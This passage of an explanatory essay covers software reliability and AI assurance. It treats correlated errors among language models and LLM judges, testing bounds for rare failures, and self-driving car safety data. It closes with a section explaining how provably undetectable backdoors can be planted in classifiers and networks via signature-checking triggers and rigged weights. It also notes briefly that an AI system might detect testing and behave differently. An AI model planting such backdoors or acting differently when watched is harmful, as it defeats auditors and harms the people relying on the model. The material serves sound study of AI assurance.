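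The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are mostly easy for the other. Two versions could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose methods A and B each have trouble with 1% of inputs, with θ = 0.1 on those inputs. If the two groups of inputs are the same, both versions fail with probability 10<sup>-4</sup>. If the groups share half their inputs, that probability only halves, to 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. It falls to 10<sup>-6</sup>, the value under independence, when they share just 1 in 100, and to zero when they share none.

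It is hard to predict how much the failures of programs built by two different methods will overlap. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as contrived. Using a different method can also make a system less reliable if it produces worse programs. In some constructed examples of systems that take a majority vote among three versions, using three different methods does worse than using one method three times, even though all the methods are equally good on average.

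Aircraft manufacturers have made different choices about software diversity. Airbus used deliberately different software on the A320, though the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against software diversity on the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. This was a good reason, since a wrong requirement can make every version fail at once. Both aircraft used more than one type of processor.

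Identical programs sometimes avoid failing together if they are in different states. Tandem made fault-tolerant computers that ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines. According to data that Littlewood and colleagues cite, this arrangement survived 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only in specific states that the two machines did not reach at the same time. It would not have helped with a fault like Ariane 5's, where both units encountered the same excessive value almost simultaneously.

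### Shared errors among language models

For a long time, cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again, now that language models write code cheaply. Developers can also use one model to check another. The benefit of both approaches depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

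In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
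| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, all the pairs on HuggingFace and 97.5% of those on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. But on Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their shared errors, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points.

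Random choice underestimates how often unrelated models would agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen, then measures agreement beyond that. This is a better way to determine whether two models are unusually alike. For a safety case, however, it matters little whether models agree because they are alike or because a wrong answer is especially plausible, since both cause shared failures.

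Some apparent errors are faults in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and flaws in the questions explained some of the agreement. Benchmarks therefore probably overstate shared error rates somewhat.

Using one model to grade another creates a similar problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. This correction is important for accurate models because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

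Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the similar models were also more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

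A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will tend to approve the mistakes they cause. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, presumably on different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

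*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while another group of models averaged 0.90. Claude and Gemini were also the two best performers, which goes against the pattern of better models making more similar mistakes. With only 62 tasks, their true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Some pairs of models may well be much more independent than others, so developers should measure the pair they intend to use.

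### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise correlations between models' errors do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence predicts. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often all the models in a group get the same question wrong. Any system that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, will be wrong at least that often, because in those cases there is no correct answer to select.

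Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed five, or 7.9%. These counts are small, and the true rate for the programming problems could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. Even so, the models failed together far more often than independent models would. If 18 independent models each failed half the time, all of them would fail together about 4 times in a million.

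The test format greatly affected how often all the models failed on the same question. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all the models missed. When the models had to answer 79 of the same questions without seeing any options, all of them were wrong on 10. With only a few options to choose from, at least one model in a large group will probably guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide a shared gap in knowledge. However, five language models graded the free-form answers and may have had blind spots of their own.

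Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. In a group of 15 models, the average correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 within the same family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Mixing models can still help if they are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers, and the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. But Chen also tested every possible group of three from the 15 models. On the harder questions, the weaker models in these groups often outvoted the strong one, and the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member.

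### Where the shared errors come from

Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests that independently built systems can fail together simply because some questions are hard for everyone. Language models also share causes of failure that the students in Virginia and California did not.

One is training data, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. If a misconception is common on the web, or little has been written about a subject, θ will be high for models from many companies at once. Even if two teams write all their own code and choose different architectures, their models can learn the same false statement from the same pages.

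Training on the outputs of other models can also give separately built models similar flaws. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use language models to write or score training examples. A model trained on another model's answers can learn that model's mistakes. If two companies use the same model as a teacher, their products may have similar flaws even though neither company has seen the other's work.

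Models can also share parts more directly. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that can process images chose the same wrong answer as a related text-only model 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A customer who bought both for redundancy would have gained almost nothing, and would have found no warning in the vendors' public descriptions.

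How much each cause contributes is uncertain. The characteristics in Kim and colleagues' analysis, such as company and accuracy, explain roughly a third to three-fifths of the variation in agreement. Overlapping training data could account for some of the rest, but testing this would require developers to disclose their training data.

### Combining different kinds of checks

If two language models tend to make the same mistakes, it may be better to pair a model with a different kind of check than with another model. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument for pairing models with people in laboratory safety. People miss hazards because they are tired, distracted or used to taking risks. A language model does not get tired, so it may notice some of the hazards people miss, even if it is less accurate overall than they are.

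Radpour illustrates the benefit with a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI system that catches 70%. Multiplying the miss rates gives

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06,

so together they would miss only 6%. But this calculation assumes independence, which is the very thing in question. With the same individual accuracies, the pair could miss anything from none of the hazards to 20%. In the worst case, the AI system misses every hazard that the person misses, and adding it achieves nothing.

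Radpour cites medical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is some evidence of a real benefit, but the figures do not measure how strongly the doctors' errors were correlated with the tool's. Radpour also warns that the errors become correlated when people accept the AI system's advice uncritically. Independence can therefore disappear after deployment, as users come to trust the system and stop checking for themselves.

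Engineers have long combined instruments that work on different physical principles, such as two ways of measuring an aircraft's altitude. This protects well against a broken sensor. Littlewood and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that design errors in the software processing the readings will be independent, and that any claim of low correlation needs its own evidence.

The most useful evidence is how well one check performs on the cases the other missed. Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards, and Radpour's AI system catches 70% of all hazards but only 40% of those the person misses. Together they will miss 12%, twice the 6% expected if they failed independently. An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this, so testers would have to collect or create hazards that people miss and count how many the AI system finds.

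## How much testing a very low failure rate would need

Testers can measure how often two checks fail together only if this happens often enough to count. Airliner rules allow about one catastrophe of each kind per billion flight hours, and at that rate even a very long test would probably end without a failure. A test without failures is still evidence about the failure rate, and a short formula can calculate how strong that evidence is.

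### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e<sup>-rT</sup>. If the test is long enough to bring that chance down to 5%, a system with a failure rate of r or worse would pass no more than one time in 20. A tester who sees no failures can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below r. For any confidence level C, the test has to last

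T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so a claim of less than one failure in a million hours takes three million clean hours.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Clean hours needed at 95% | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
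| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Lowering the confidence level does not help much. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour takes 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure at 99% confidence, and still takes 700 million at 50%. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement at 95% confidence rises from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a target of a 10<sup>-9</sup> chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

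Testing faster than real time can help if the system seldom has to act. For the same target, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Reactor protection systems rarely have to act, so regulators can set their targets per demand instead of per hour. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports a target of 10<sup>-7</sup> failures per demand for Britain's Sizewell B plant and 10<sup>-9</sup> for a later British reactor proposal. At one simulated demand a second, the zero-failure formula gives 347 days of testing for the Sizewell B target and 95 years for the later one. The tests can be split among computers, but Littlewood and Strigini caution that the main doubt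 then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption that latent defects can easily violate. For example, ten thousand of the Boeing 787's generator control units could each have run for 200 days without failing. Those 48 million failure-free hours would support a claim of less than one failure in 16 million hours, yet every unit left running would have shut down on day 248.

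### Testing the parts separately

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed, because each part can meet a much looser limit. In the airliner design, the hidden failure has a probability of 10<sup>-3</sup> and the evident one has a rate of 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour. About 3,000 inspections that find no hidden failure and 3 million hours without the evident one would support these two figures, each at 95% confidence. Demonstrating the combined rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour directly would take a thousand times as many hours.

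This saving is real only if the two failures are independent, and no test of reasonable length can establish that. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate were 10 times in 100 million hours, the versions would not be independent, but testers would need more than 1,000 years for a reasonable chance of seeing even one such failure. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's, which can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs, therefore cannot prove it for extremely reliable ones.

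### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Developers normally fix each bug that testing reveals, and reliability growth models are meant to predict the repaired program's failure rate from its earlier failures. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to data from six programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even the most favourable of the six programs would need 45,000 years.

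*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that debugging improves a program more slowly over time because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, increasing the total testing time twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

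A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair except through another long run without failures.

### A clean run supports only about as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect after watching a system run perfectly. They used Bayesian inference, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t<sub>0</sub> clean hours should put the chance of at least t more at

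t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. In general, the chance that it will run without failure for as long again is 50%, so a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

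This result depends on one mathematical description of ignorance, and others are reasonable. But the zero-failure formula gives the same answer at 50% confidence, so the choice of description probably makes little practical difference.

An observer with good reasons to trust the system can start with more confidence in it, but then most of the final confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. That observer must more or less believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

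For software, such reasons come largely from development assurance. If a development method has worked in all n of its previous projects, and an observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, the probability is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

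Littlewood and Strigini argued that DO-178, the aviation software standard, requires a very low failure probability but accepts evidence that cannot demonstrate it. By 2011, some engineers were citing this argument to defend the standard, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup>, regulators are right not to ask for it. Others thought it pointless to assign probabilities to design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini replied that both groups still have to argue that their preferred practices make accidents rarer, which is a claim about probability.

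Levy and Perl (2026) state in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash was due to a failure of software certified under the standard. Failure here means that the software departed from its requirements. The two 737 MAX crashes are therefore not counted, because MCAS did what its requirements specified on both flights.

### Self-driving cars

Cars are a better test of the formula than airliners, because fatal crashes are more common and fleets cover large distances. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher:

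3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10<sup>-8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover roughly 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The criticism of the fleet size is fair, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before selling the cars, and a fleet of 100,000 would already expose the public to any remaining defects.

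Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now reached this scale. Its cars had covered more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, so they probably passed 275 million in early July.

The 275 million miles are enough only if they include no deaths, and Waymo's miles include at least one. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. The death counts even though the Waymo car may well not have been at fault, because the human figure also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million.

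The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be chance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US insurance industry research group IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that this reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample.

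Part of Waymo's safety advantage may come from the cars rather than the driving software. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the figures compare new vehicles that have expensive sensors to an average that includes old cars, so they may largely measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking. That would matter little to a passenger, but it would weaken the figures as evidence about the software.

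The figures also apply only to where and how the cars drove. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no related crashes in Phoenix. Waymo's results are weak evidence about its competitors' safety. The IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

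Software updates weaken the evidence further. Waymo's cars cover about 17 million miles a month. If the company replaced the software every month and could count only the current version's miles, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the rate for human drivers. Ignoring earlier miles would be too pessimistic, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. But counting them in full is justified only if no update has made anything worse, and the A320 was recalled in 2025 after an update made something worse.

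### Starting with some confidence

Every company that puts a car on the road already has some reason to think it safe. Lorenzo Strigini, whose reply Jones quotes, thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference can calculate this without a complete description of the developer's prior confidence. The developer makes one limited statement about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with it.

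Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before the first mile, that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, h. The least favourable case puts that 90% at exactly h/10 and the other 10% just above h. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e<sup>0.9hn</sup>.

They reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, at 76 million miles. The table gives the distance for other starting points.

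| Initial confidence that the rate is at most h/10 | Clean miles for 95% | Clean miles for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million | 468 million |
| 80% | 159 million | 327 million |
| 90% | 76 million | 244 million |
| Zero-failure formula | 275 million | 422 million |

The method can reduce the driving required by almost three-quarters, but only if engineers can justify being 90% sure at the start. With an initial confidence of 50%, it requires slightly more driving than the simple formula. It also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini says that later work has tried to allow for changes, but that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on initial confidence.

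### Simulating rare events

Testers can also save effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method for vehicles, drones and robots. A statistical model first estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The testers then use importance sampling, which means running many simulations near that boundary, along with some ordinary ones, and weighting each result by how often the situation would arise in normal use.

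Imagine that one trip in a million involves sudden braking at a very short distance, and that the system crashes in 10% of those cases. The overall crash probability is 10<sup>-7</sup>, so random simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce one crash. If the testers instead take half of 10,000 runs from the dangerous situation, they will see about 500 crashes. That situation is now 500,000 times more common than in real life, so each crash counts for only 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>:

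500 × 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> ÷ 10,000 = 10<sup>-7</sup>.

They get the right answer from a thousandth of the runs. DNV reports that the method produced tighter limits on the failure rate than random testing in simulations of cruise control and a small drone.

DNV states that the result depends on an accurate simulator and on correct figures for how often each situation occurs. If sudden braking actually happens once in 10,000 trips, the estimate above is a hundred times too low. The method is also much better at measuring a known danger than at finding an unknown one. In the example, only the 5,000 ordinary runs test for defects unrelated to sudden braking, and if none of them failed, that would rule out only a failure rate above about 6 in 10,000.

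### Certificates for neural networks

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems in two stages. A public authority first decides what failure probability is acceptable and which input variations the system must handle, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer must then show statistically that the system stays within that limit. This separates a political decision from a technical one, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test without seeing its code or parameters.

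The test uses a tool called RoMA, which takes an input that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, transforming them mathematically if necessary. If they do, it uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

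The bell curve lets a modest sample support a claim about very rare failures, but it is also the weakest part of the method. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 10,000 samples typically lies just under four, so the method has to extrapolate beyond that point. A latent defect may well be an isolated pocket of bad behaviour that does not fit the curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss one and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

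In the cited tests, RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations for networks of about 300 neurons, and within 0.17 percentage points for a language model given text with typing errors. That accuracy is good for failure rates of several percent, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup>. The language model's scores also often failed the check for a bell curve, and the method cannot issue a formal certificate when that happens.

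Their main example is an automatic braking system with a target of 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour. It illustrates the procedure and contains no test results. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the sample size in advance using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. To keep the error within 10<sup>-9</sup> at 99% confidence, this gives

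4.6 ÷ (2 × 10<sup>-18</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> samples,

about 500 million times as many as the zero-failure formula requires. The certificate therefore seems useful for much weaker targets, perhaps one failure in 1,000 inputs, where the same calculation gives about 2.3 million samples.

A certificate also lapses after any material update, and it does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. The exclusion of attacks is important because an attacker can choose a trigger that random sampling would almost never include.

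### Proof instead of sampling

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which exhaustive testing can do only for very small systems. Engineers state a property, such as "this counter never overflows", and prove that the program always has it. An attempt to prove this for the 787's control units would have failed, leading engineers to the bug without anyone waiting 248 days.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around guarantees of this kind. Each system would need:

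- a safety specification, which defines mathematically what effects are acceptable;
- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

The guarantee could be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, partly because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They also point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw an analogy with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade.

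A proof covers only what its specification and world model include. Engineers could have correctly proved that no single MCAS activation would move the 737 MAX's stabiliser more than 2.5°, but the specification would have been wrong because it ignored repeated activations. Ariane 5's engineers could have proved that the velocity value would always fit in the variable that stored it if the rocket followed Ariane 4's path. Their world model would have been wrong because Ariane 5 followed a different path.

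Dalrymple and colleagues know that terms such as "harm" are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications or world models at once, and making the models conservative. This could work for a system with a narrow task, such as keeping two aircraft apart, where physics describes most of what matters. It is much harder to see how it would work for a chatbot, because the world model would have to predict what people do with the chatbot's answers. There is also little evidence on how often proofs mislead in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

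Network size is a separate obstacle. Levy and Perl note that exact verification becomes impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and large language models are far larger.

Writing the proofs used to be another major obstacle, because specialists had to spell out each one in enough detail for a computer to check. AI has changed this quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in optimisation, and it passed the proof checker Lean (Huiberts, November 2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, December 2026) describes another machine-checked result from the same day, on the fastest way to compute the Fourier transform. Because Lean checks every step, nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

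These theorems are about mathematics rather than product safety, but AI systems that can prove them should also make it much easier to prove properties of ordinary software. The remaining work is to decide what to prove and whether the assumptions match reality. Easier proofs help less with a large neural network, because nobody has written a specification for most of the behaviour people care about.

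AI has also made it cheaper to find flaws that expert review missed. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, had survived two years of public scrutiny. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (July 2026) reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it (PostQuantum.com, September 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

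Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, two years without a successful attack would have justified only a 50% chance of another two years without one. Even that estimate assumes that the people and tools looking for flaws stay equally capable, and in HAWK's case they had improved enormously.

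## Backdoors that provably escape testing

Unlike HAWK's designers, who invited others to look for flaws in it, someone who plants a backdoor in an AI model wants to keep it hidden, and can use digital signatures to do so. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

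Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret key, which it can use to change the last few digits of any requested loan amount so that the model approves the loan. It could sell this service to applicants.

### Why random tests miss the trigger

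The simplest trigger is a secret phrase. If a model reads text in units called tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible 20-token phrases is

50,000<sup>20</sup> ≈ 10<sup>94</sup>.

Nobody could try every possible 20-token phrase, and long test documents hardly help. A million-token document contains about a million such phrases, so a trillion of these documents would still have only about a 1 in 10<sup>76</sup> chance of including the one that triggers the backdoor.

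If a model passed a trillion random tests without a failure, the zero-failure formula would support a claim that fewer than about 3 random inputs in a trillion cause a failure. That claim would be true even of the backdoored model, but it would give little assurance of safety, because the attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can make the model fail every time.

But the number of possible phrases is not enough on its own to protect the secret. If the model's output changed slightly with each correct token, a tester could find the phrase one token at a time, in at most 20 × 50,000 = 1 million tests. Someone reading the model's weights (its numerical parameters) might find traces of the phrase. And once the attacker had used the phrase, anyone who saw the input could use it too.

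### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one produced by an honest run of the same training procedure with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

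A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even testers who have the complete model, including every weight, cannot detect it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, since a tester with the weights can also run any test that needs only the outputs.

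### A trigger that works like a signature

The black-box result is the one that covers every classifier. A digital signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid new signature, even after seeing many signed messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

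The attacker starts with an ordinary trained model and adds a signature checker containing the public key. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer.

Suppose a tester finds an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The two models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so this input must contain one. The tester does not have the private key, so they have forged a signature. Any efficient way of finding the backdoor through queries would therefore also be an efficient way of forging signatures, which the signature scheme is designed to prevent.

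This argument applies to every method of choosing test inputs, including methods nobody has invented yet. A tester might still find a weakness in the particular signature scheme, as Claude did in HAWK, but the attacker can choose among many schemes. Unlike a secret phrase, a signature has no effect if it is only partly correct, and seeing one input that triggers the backdoor does not help anyone make another.

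Even a tester who has the model's weights cannot feasibly find a working trigger, because the model contains only the public key. But Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the tester may well notice the signature checker. They show that some checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, which would look more natural, but they do not prove that this hides the checkers.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is modestly larger. Weights that don't change during training would be unusual, so a certifier who tried to train the model further would have good reason to be suspicious.

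### When the auditor can read the weights

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the network's weights is much harder. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues did it for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer whose weights the developer draws at random.

One kind of backdoor uses random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the inputs. The attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure, but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret set of numbers to any input then flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the model's decision. An auditor would have to solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to tell the rigged weights from properly drawn ones. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems.

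The other kind uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Here the auditor would have to solve a problem called sparse PCA, which means detecting that random data varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the data's coordinates.

These backdoors have weaknesses. The attacker adds the same secret to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy the secret. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power. The 2022 proofs also do not show that the backdoor would survive training all of a network's layers, which is how most modern networks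 are trained.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to a much wider range of networks, including more realistic ones. It assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, meaning that they scramble the program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. A regulator could also refuse to certify obfuscated models.

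In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to the weights of a finished image classifier's last layers and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. On this and two other image collections, three existing detection tools did little better than guessing. But the proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy that has only the noise. An auditor with the original weights would see that somebody had changed them, and could ask why.

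*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another backdoor for modern networks, but its undetectability is a conjecture, because the 2022 proofs do not carry over.

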